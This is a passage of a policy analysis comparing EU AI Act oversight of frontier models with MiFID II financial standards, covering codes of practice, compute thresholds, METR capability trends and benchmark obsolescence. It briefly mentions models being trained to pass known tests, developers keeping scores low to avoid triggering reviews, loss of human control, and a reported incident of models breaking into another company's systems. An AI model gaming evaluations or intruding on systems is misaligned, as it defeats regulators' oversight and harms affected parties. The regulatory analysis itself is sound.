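- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are about as general as the duty in MiFID II to have "effective" controls on trading algorithms. They include no test that could go out of date, and what counts as the state of the art will change without an amendment. But companies can't follow standardised protocols until somebody has written them. Article 55 also leaves open how much risk may remain after mitigation, which is probably the most important question about a dangerous model.

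### What the Commission can add in binding form

The Commission can fill in parts of Article 53 by delegated act. It can change the lists of what the documentation must contain and set methods for calculating some of the entries, such as a model's energy use. It can also adjust the criteria for systemic risk. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that these powers last five years and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

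Article 55 contains no such power. The Commission can therefore make binding rules on how a company calculates a model's energy use, but has no ordinary power to make them for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. For algorithmic trading, by contrast, Article 17 of MiFID II required ESMA to draft standards on the controls themselves.

There are two exceptions, both fallbacks. Under Article 56, the Commission may adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A code was ready in time, so the Commission could now adopt such rules only if the AI Office found it inadequate. Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" if it has asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they have not delivered a suitable one. The Commission has not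 yet requested a standard on general-purpose models.

The Commission has clearly used its power to adopt implementing acts on procedure. A 2025 act set up a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't see how the Commission is testing its model. This is sensible, because a company that knew the tests could train the model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous twelve months. A provider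 accused of a breach has at least 21 days to answer in writing.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* in early December 2025 that the Commission was drafting this act. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, after a committee of national officials had given its opinion. That is quick by MiFID II standards, partly because the Parliament and the Council have no veto over implementing acts. Even so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the act entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it regulates took effect.

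The Act also contains a quicker way to make detailed requirements binding. Article 53 requires providers to summarise their training data using a template from the AI Office. Under MiFID II, such a template would normally be an implementing technical standard. The AI Office's template needs no separate act because Article 53 already requires providers to use it.

### Technical detail from private bodies

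The word "standard" means different things in MiFID II and the AI Act. A public authority drafts a MiFID II technical standard, which is legally binding on firms. A harmonised standard under the AI Act is a voluntary document that expert committees at CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write at the Commission's request.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The supervisor must then assume at first that the company meets the duties the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that it is good enough.

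The EU has long regulated products such as machinery and medical devices in this way, and the AI Act extends the approach to AI. For high-risk systems, the results so far are poor. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, which the Commission extended in June, and then missed the new deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, which covers quality management, a company's internal procedures for making sure its systems comply. The others are still in development.

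The first standard thus came 41 months after the request, whereas most of MiFID II's first technical standards were law within 34 months of the statute. The comparison somewhat favours ESMA, which built on the first MiFID and decades of securities regulation, while the AI committee had few established methods to start from. But the comparison gives no evidence that private bodies write technical rules faster than a public authority does.

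### How late standards postponed the law

The Act did not make the duties on high-risk systems depend on these standards. Companies could have complied in other ways, and most of the duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

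The Commission had proposed this delay in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. Legislators had delayed MiFID II in much the same way ten years earlier because its technical standards were late. Those standards were compulsory, so firms could not finish their systems without them. The AI standards delayed the law even though they were voluntary, which suggests that many companies had no other practical plan for complying.

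Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a Commission proposal that made the delay depend on whether the standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. ISDA wants a similar arrangement for financial law, but rejects a long-stop date. The Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's condition and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will have to either let the duties apply without them or pass another statute.

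The rules for frontier models were not delayed in this way. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission had still not requested any standard for them by October 2026. The Code of Practice made it possible to apply them without standards.

### For and against private standard-setting

The Commission may yet request standards for frontier models, so the merits of the private route matter. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) makes the case for standards in general. The Act uses terms like "appropriate" data and "effective" human oversight, which a good standard would turn into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without one, each company pays lawyers to interpret the law, which is hardest on small companies. The paper cites, as a model of precision, an EU specification for tests that diagnose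 diseases such as HIV, which sets how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what result counts as a pass.

Private standard-setting also gives the EU access to people who know the technology, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Public authorities can struggle to obtain this knowledge, as ESMA did with algorithmic trading. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a company can use a better method that a binding standard might forbid.

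However, the specification for diagnostic tests came from the Commission, so it supports precise standards but not private ones. Pouget and Zuhdi also doubted that AI standards could be as exact. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece, but they must judge a machine-learning system mostly by testing it as a whole, and good results in one situation may not carry over to another. A study by the Commission's research centre had rated all eight of the promising AI standards it examined as middling or poor in maturity and detail.

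Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, raises the more basic objection that technical standards involve value judgements. A standard on fairness has to say which differences in treatment are acceptable, and the engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide that. Gornet interviewed members of the European committee writing the AI standards and found that they tend to avoid such decisions by keeping the text general. The main standard may therefore largely repeat the law it was meant to explain. Pouget and Zuhdi likewise reported that standard-setters did not want to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority.

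Gornet also found that large multinational companies are over-represented. They can send teams of experts, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. Many finished standards are behind a paywall, although the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Because companies often have to follow the standards in practice, Gornet considers it a problem that private bodies write them.

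*Meroni* raised a similar worry about who makes the choices, although the doctrine is harder to apply to standards that are formally voluntary. The worry is probably more serious for frontier models than for most products. A committee on machinery can draw on many manufacturers, and on insurers and safety inspectors with decades of accident records. Only a few companies have built a frontier model, so a committee that wanted first-hand experience in deciding what to test would have to get most of it from the companies that would have to pass the tests.

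### How the Code of Practice came about

The AI Act provided for a code of practice to cover the period before standards existed. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting it written. The office may invite providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, academics and companies that build on the models may support the work.

Drafting of the Code began at the end of September 2024 under independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, and the experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The final text came out about ten weeks later than the Act required, but three weeks before the duties began to apply. The process took less than ten months, partly because the Code did not have to go through the stage after drafting that took well over a year for MiFID II's standards.

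Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers have signed the code of practice, with the exception of Meta. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55, but must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". This is close to "comply or explain", except that the company itself must explain.

### What the safety chapter asks

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright relate to Article 53, and its much longer chapter on safety and security relates to Article 55. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which mostly describe a process. The company first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It must always consider whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether humans could lose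 control of the model. It tests the model for these dangers, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, and it must report any serious incidents later.

Commitment 8, on who inside the company is responsible for risk, shows how detailed the chapter is. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the company must assign the roles of overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code was meant to explain Article 55, but companies needed more clarity about the four roles, so the Commission published this study in October 2026, fifteen months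 after the Code. The study interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and ends with a checklist.

The Code also leaves much to each company's framework, including the criteria for acceptable risk, which the company sets and must justify. Setting these criteria is a policy choice that ESMA could not make in a technical standard. Neither Article 55 nor the Code makes this choice, so the developer does, subject to any objections from the AI Office. This may be defensible while nobody agrees on how to measure the risks, but it means that two companies can follow the same Code and accept different levels of danger.

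### Updating the Code

Article 56 sets very few rules for changing the Code. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the Code's review and adaptation where appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. The article sets no deadline, requires no vote, and gives the Parliament and the Council no period in which to object. The AI Office could therefore arrange a small correction to the Code in weeks, while correcting a technical standard would take many months.

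A larger change would be more delicate because companies choose whether to sign the Code. Article 56 does not specify whether a company that signed the old version is committed to the new one. If a revision added an expensive test, some companies might refuse to sign it, and the AI Office would have to weigh a stronger text against a shorter list of signatories. ESMA doesn't have this problem with its guidelines, since firms do not sign them and cannot withdraw.

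### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Under Articles 53 and 55, only harmonised standards give companies a presumption of conformity. Until a standard is published, companies may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume that a company following the Code complies.

Under the original Act, the Commission could approve the Code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. Regulation 2026/1744 removed this power, on the ground that the Commission should adopt such acts only where strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes did not need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. The same regulation also replaced a planned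 binding template for monitoring high-risk systems with guidance. The EU thus reduced Level 2 powers in AI law less than a year after it began postponing Level 2 measures in finance.

The amendment removed the procedure for approving a code, but Articles 53 and 55 still refer to companies that do not follow an "approved" one. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, make it fairly clear that an assessment of adequacy is now enough. A company in a dispute might still try to rely on the wording of the articles.

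### Level 2 or Level 3?

In some ways the Code resembles a Level 2 measure. The statute provided for it, listed the subjects it should cover and set a date, much as an empowerment does. The Code also serves the purpose of a technical standard, because it contains most of the agreed detail on how to meet Article 55.

The Code nevertheless has the legal force of Level 3. The Commission did not adopt it as law, the Parliament and the Council could not veto it, and a company may depart from it by showing that another method works. A penalty has to rest on a breach of the Act. The Code is better classed as Level 3 because these features decide what a company may do and what the AI Office has to prove. The case for this is stronger than it was in 2025, now that Regulation 2026/1744 has removed the approval procedure.

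Guidance works under MiFID II partly because there are binding rules between it and the statute. If a firm ignores ESMA's guideline on suitability, its supervisor can turn to the three tests in the delegated regulation. The AI Office has no such rules to turn to when a developer ignores the Code, so it has to argue from the general wording of Article 55 about what counts as the state of the art. The Code would be useful evidence of that, especially if most competitors follow it, but a company with good lawyers could contest the point for years.

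Legal challenges would also work differently. The French Banking Federation could challenge the EBA's guidelines because the French supervisor had issued a notice adopting them. National authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so there would normally be no such notice to challenge. A developer that thought the Code went beyond the Act would probably have to wait for a Commission decision against the developer, then challenge that decision in the EU courts.

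### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission has also published its own guidelines on the practices that the Act bans and on what counts as an AI system, as the European Commission's *AI Act* notes. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on general-purpose models. These mainly cover who has the duties, including which models count as general-purpose, when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, and which releases qualify for the open-source exemption. They are Level 3 in the ordinary sense, because they interpret the law without binding the courts.

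They also give companies a reason to sign the Code. The Commission said that for signatories it would focus on checking whether they follow the Code, while other companies might receive more requests for information. Investment firms follow ESMA's guidelines for a similar reason.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine a provider that broke these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the provider's commitments under the Code.

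The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them the "first tool of choice" and says that the office may use its formal powers where they are not enough. This is a reasonable start while the supervisor is still learning, but the dialogues are private, and other companies may never find out what the office accepts from one. ESMA's published answers address this problem under MiFID II. The AI Office could do the same by publishing its conclusions without the company's name or secrets.

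Regulation 2026/1744 widened the AI Office's role by making it the only supervisor for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same authority therefore usually supervises both a chatbot and the model behind it. For these systems, the office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU.

ESMA, the Commission and the national authorities share the work under MiFID II, but the Commission can do nearly all of it for frontier models. It adopts the binding acts, issues guidelines, judges whether the Code is adequate, and investigates and fines companies through the AI Office. This avoids the differences between countries that cause problems in financial supervision, and it lets the people who see a new problem during an investigation change the guidance quickly. It also removes a check, because the Parliament and the Council can see where ESMA and the Commission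 disagree about a technical standard, but outsiders might never hear of a disagreement between the AI Office and the rest of the Commission.

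## What happens when models change faster than the technical standard

Changing a technical standard under MiFID II can take two years, while AI companies release new frontier models every few months. This mismatch matters more when the models' abilities grow quickly and when a given rule depends heavily on those abilities.

### Growth during one rule-making cycle

If an ability doubles every *D* months, a standard that takes *T* months to change stays in place for *T*/*D* doublings. Over that time the ability grows by a factor of

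2^(*T*/*D*)

The best-known estimate of *D* comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

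| Months to change the standard | Growth if the length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 | about 100 times | 11 times |
| 36 | about 1,000 times | 35 times |

At the faster pace, models could handle software tasks about 100 times as long by the time a two-year revision took effect. If lawmakers accepted fourfold growth (two doublings) between versions, they would have just over seven months for the whole procedure. An undisputed standard needs about six months after ESMA submits its draft, which would leave about five weeks to write the draft and consult on it.

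METR has observed a somewhat slower rise. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete tasks of about 50 minutes, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours. That is an increase by a factor of about 32 in 20 months, or one doubling every four months. At that pace, the increase over two years would be a factor of 64. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them is only a rough check on the trend.

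### What METR's figures measure

METR pays professionals to attempt each task and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The headline figure, called the 50% time horizon, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. A model with a horizon of 27 hours therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 27 hours.

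The growth rate is more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every length by the same factor does not affect the growth factor. But the doubling time is in the exponent, so a 10% change in it would turn the two-year factor of 100 into anything from about 67 to 170.

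A hundredfold increase in length can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its length. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found METR's assumption about difficulty close to right outside that flat stretch.

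METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, that a computer can score the results, and that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He found that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from the chart gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI had measured and 41 times those Google had measured. A constant gap would not change the growth factor, but Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Although that period is short, the slower growth suggests that the factor of 100 is too high for everyday work.

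Similar evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. When it gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A rule tied to hacking skill might therefore become outdated sooner than one tied to judgement. METR did not measure how quickly models get better at helping someone build a weapon, which could be faster or slower than their progress in software.

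### Which provisions age, and why

Many provisions in a technical standard do not depend on how capable the models are. The table lists types of provision roughly by how quickly they become outdated, slowest first. This order is a judgement, and a provision's wording can matter more than its type.

| Type of provision | AI example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Process and reporting | Name the people responsible for risk, and report serious incidents | Very little, unless it sets a fixed interval |
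| Security | Protect a model's weights from theft | Better attacks, if the rule names a particular defence |
| Definitions and thresholds | Stricter duties for models above a set amount of training compute | A weaker link between the number and the danger it stands for |
| Numerical limits | Block 99% of harmful requests | Growth in use, or new kinds of request |
| Named tests | Run a particular benchmark before release | Models that reach the top score or train for the test |

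A duty to name the people responsible for risk suits a model of any size. The European Commission's study of Commitment 8 in the Code of Practice notes that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries, so the idea has already been applied to other technologies. Duties that set fixed intervals adapt less well. RTS 6 requires trading firms to assess their algorithms once a year. Under an AI rule with the same interval, models could be handling tasks ten times as long by the next assessment. A rule that required a new assessment after each major training run would keep pace better.

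A rule that requires a particular encryption method becomes useless once somebody breaks that method. AI models may make this happen sooner, since they are good at software. By contrast, a general duty to protect a model's weights from theft can last for decades.

A numerical limit can fail even if the models do not improve. Suppose the standard requires a model to block 99% of harmful requests. A model that just meets this limit and receives 1,000 such requests a day lets ten through. If it becomes popular and receives a million a day, it lets 10,000 through and still complies. One solution is to tie the number to something that changes with use. The stress test in RTS 6 grows with the firm's recent trading volumes, so nobody has to amend the standard when volumes rise.

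### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total measures the computing power, or compute, used in training.

Compute was a sensible measure because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. A developer also has to plan and pay for compute in advance, so it can tell before training ends whether the stricter duties will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. When negotiators settled on the threshold at the end of 2023, outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above it and nearly every other model below, so it separated frontier models from the rest fairly well at the time.

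Two changes have since weakened the threshold, with opposite effects. Cheaper and faster chips let more companies train above 10²⁵ operations, including companies well behind the leaders. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Meanwhile, better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and would escape the presumption. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute after training that the threshold does not count.

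Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If the stricter duties should apply only to the leading models, the threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. If the duties should apply to every model that could do a certain amount of harm, better training methods are a reason to lower it. The first aim is closer to the wording of the Act, which refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but raising the threshold could free a model from the stricter duties even though it is no safer than before.

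Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. On that view, engineers could not calculate the correct threshold, because legislators have not decided how much uncertainty to tolerate. The threshold would therefore fit better in an ordinary delegated act than in a MiFID II technical standard, which must not contain policy choices.

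The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons (ai-act-law.eu). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had still not committed to a change.

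The procedure does not explain this delay, because the Commission needs neither a new statute nor a draft from an outside agency, and the Parliament and the Council would have only a few months to object. More probably, the Commission is reluctant to decide which companies should carry the heavier duties. It may also value predictability, since developers plan expensive training runs around the number.

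Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. This makes an outdated threshold much less dangerous, provided that somebody notices the model. If too many models are above the threshold, smaller developers pay for duties they may not need, and the AI Office has less time for the most dangerous models.

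### A benchmark that fell within months

A test named in a technical standard can become outdated much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It tests planning, memory and exploration by putting a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Frontier models scored under 1% at launch.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
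|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Standard | Under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, and no law refers to it, but a technical standard could have used it as a threshold. Suppose that in March 2026 the Commission had started work on a standard requiring an outside safety review of any model that scored above 50%. That score would have seemed far off, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that a model passed it on the standard setup by early September. On a two-year cycle, the standard would have entered into force in March 2028, and by then it would probably have required a review of every frontier model. That might be a good rule, but legislators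 could have written it into the statute without mentioning a benchmark.

Another problem, as the two scores for the same model show, is that results can depend on the test setup. The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that did badly on the official setup. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense that reasoning when it grew too long.

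Testing models with a common setup makes them easier to compare, but the higher score is usually more relevant to a safety regulator, who needs to know what a determined user could get a model to do. OpenAI had good reason to find the settings that raised its score, because a high score is good publicity. If a high score instead triggered an expensive review, a developer would have a reason to leave those settings off. A standard that named the test but not the setup would let the company choose its own result, but a fixed setup would soon fall behind how people use the models.

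The test may change too. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. A standard could cite the version from a fixed date, which would become outdated, or whatever version is current. Citing the current version would let a private foundation change the effect of EU law, the kind of delegation that *Meroni* restricts.

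METR's own test also became outdated quickly. In January 2026, METR enlarged it to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Soon afterwards, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was nearly too easy to measure the model. By May, METR was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it published results on harder tasks. Even a specialist organisation with no legislature to consult had to renew its test twice in less than two years.

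Harder tests also take more work to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of 40 tasks that take 40 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work. Partly for this reason, METR's figures for how long the new tasks take humans are mostly estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models cannot yet take over writing replacement tests. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

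### What an outdated standard does

The most obvious harm is waste. A company has to run the old test, document the result and perhaps pay an outside reviewer, even though everyone knows what it will be. The best-execution reports under MiFID II caused this kind of waste for years.

A worse problem is that an outdated standard can give false assurance. Suppose a standard written in early 2025 told developers to test whether a model could break into a computer system in an exercise that takes a skilled person an hour, and to add safeguards if it could. By late 2026 every leading model might pass the exercise, so all of them would get the same safeguards, and nobody would have to find out which ones could carry out an attack that takes a skilled person a week. A company could truthfully say that it met the EU standard. Its customers, and perhaps its own managers, might then worry less than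 they should.

An outdated standard can also leave out a danger entirely. For example, a test of what a chatbot tells users does not cover what the same model does when it works for hours with access to email and a bank account. The general duties in Article 55 would still apply, just as Article 17 of MiFID II applied to neural networks, but engineers with a fixed budget will tend to spend it first on the test an inspector will ask about.

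The harm an outdated standard does depends on its legal effect. Under MiFID II, a firm that follows the detailed rules can still breach the general duty. Under the AI Act, a developer that followed a harmonised standard would have a presumption of conformity, even if the standard were outdated, and the AI Office would have to prove that the developer's tests were inadequate. For frontier models, a standard that arrived on time and then stayed unchanged for five years could do more harm than a late one, although most of the criticism has been about delays to the standards for high-risk systems.

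### The case for a late rule

An outdated binding rule can still be better than none. A test that is too easy for the leading models may remain useful for a company that has just entered the market or would otherwise test nothing. It also gives the supervisor something more definite to enforce than "state of the art". And if every developer keeps running the same test, the supervisor can compare new models with old ones until models start reaching the maximum score.

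Updating technical standards quickly also carries risks, because new tests often contain mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its published measurements, which it could do immediately on its website. If a technical standard had copied the faulty method into law, developers would have had to keep using it until the EU amended the standard. A slower process would have been more likely to catch the error before it became binding.

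These arguments are convincing for duties that set a minimum. A company that reports incidents on an old form still reports them, and the supervisor can ask for whatever the form leaves out. The arguments are much weaker where passing a test entitles a company to release a model or presume that it complies with the law, because the old result then replaces an assessment that the supervisor should still make.

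## Powers that act faster than a technical standard

When a new danger appears, a regulator may have to act before anyone can amend the technical standard. EU financial law gives ESMA some ways to do this, the UK has chosen another, and the AI Act gives the Commission its own powers. In July 2026, days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. That incident is a useful test of what each approach can do.

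### Temporary product bans

Article 40 of MiFIR lets ESMA temporarily ban or restrict a type of financial activity, or the sale of a financial product, throughout the EU. ESMA may do this only if the product or activity raises a significant investor protection concern or threatens markets or financial stability, existing EU rules fail to deal with the problem, and national authorities have done too little about it. ESMA may act before anyone has sold the product.

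ESMA must also ensure that a ban's harm to markets and investors is not disproportionate to its benefits. It must notify the national authorities beforehand and publish its decision, which cannot apply to past conduct. It must review a ban at least every six months, and after two renewals it may extend the ban for a year at a time. The Court of Justice upheld ESMA's short-selling powers because they were subject to similar conditions.

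ESMA first used Article 40 in 2018, on binary options and contracts for difference (CFDs). A binary option typically pays a fixed sum if a price is above a certain level at a set time, and nothing otherwise. A CFD pays the change in the price of an asset the client doesn't own, usually with leverage. At 30 to 1, for example, €100 controls a position worth €3,000, so a fall of about 3.3% wipes out the €100. ESMA (2018) reported that national authorities had found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses per client of between €1,600 and €29,000.

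ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients. For CFDs, it capped leverage at levels from 30:1 to 2:1, depending on the asset, and stopped clients from losing more than they had in their accounts. It also required each CFD provider to publish the share of its retail accounts that lost money.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2018 | ESMA's power takes effect |
| 18 January to 5 February 2018 | ESMA asks for evidence and receives almost 18,500 responses |
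| 23 March 2018 | ESMA's board agrees the measures |
| 1 June 2018 | The measures appear in the Official Journal |
| 2 July 2018 | The ban on binary options starts |
| 1 August 2018 | The limits on CFDs start |
| July 2019 | Both measures expire after three renewals |

The ban on binary options took effect five and a half months after the call for evidence, which is far quicker than a technical standard but slow for an emergency power. More than three of those months came after the board agreed to the ban, partly because ESMA wanted to give firms time to adapt their systems. ESMA (2020) wrote in technical advice to the Commission that it and the national authorities had been worried about these products for many years.

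At the time, each measure lasted only three months. The short duration made mistakes easy to correct. At the first renewal, ESMA exempted some longer-term binary options that posed less danger to clients. It also allowed a shorter risk warning, because the original did not fit within advertisers' character limits. But firms found it hard to plan three months at a time, and ESMA found the renewals burdensome. Legislators later extended the duration to six months. In its 2020 advice, ESMA asked for a further extension to 18 months, or for a way to make its measures permanent.

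ESMA stopped renewing the CFD limits because most national authorities had adopted permanent rules at least as strict (ESMA, 2019). It had to give an opinion on each national measure and had issued 51 by February 2020. Most authorities copied ESMA's rules but some did not, so firms working across borders again faced requirements that differed between countries.

The authorised retail market for binary options disappeared. Costs fell for CFD clients, although the share of accounts in profit stayed about the same. But more clients asked their firms to treat them as professionals, whom the limits did not protect, and some moved to providers outside the EU. Others switched to similar products such as turbos, which are also leveraged bets on prices. ESMA's *Product Intervention* records that the Dutch authority proposed restrictions on turbos in 2021 and the German authority did so in 2025, and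 it lists no further EU-wide bans.

A national authority can act much faster than ESMA did. Under Article 42 of MiFIR, it must normally give the other authorities a month's notice, but in exceptional cases it can impose a provisional measure of up to three months with 24 hours' notice.

A power like Article 40 would help with frontier AI if several developers were doing the same dangerous thing, because one decision would cover them all.

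### No-action letters and public statements

Sometimes a rule itself causes the urgent problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has dealt with this for over 50 years through no-action letters, in which its staff say they will not recommend enforcement against particular conduct. ESMA now has a power of the same name, but the law review article *Pat on the Shoulder or Real Empowerment?* argues that the new power combines ones ESMA already had.

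ESMA may use its power under Article 9a of its founding regulation only in "exceptional circumstances". The version on EUR-Lex lists the permitted reasons: two laws may conflict, the lack of a Level 2 measure may leave a duty's meaning in doubt, or the lack of guidelines may cause practical difficulties. ESMA must describe the problem to the Commission and the national authorities. It can then issue opinions on how the authorities should enforce the law in the meantime.

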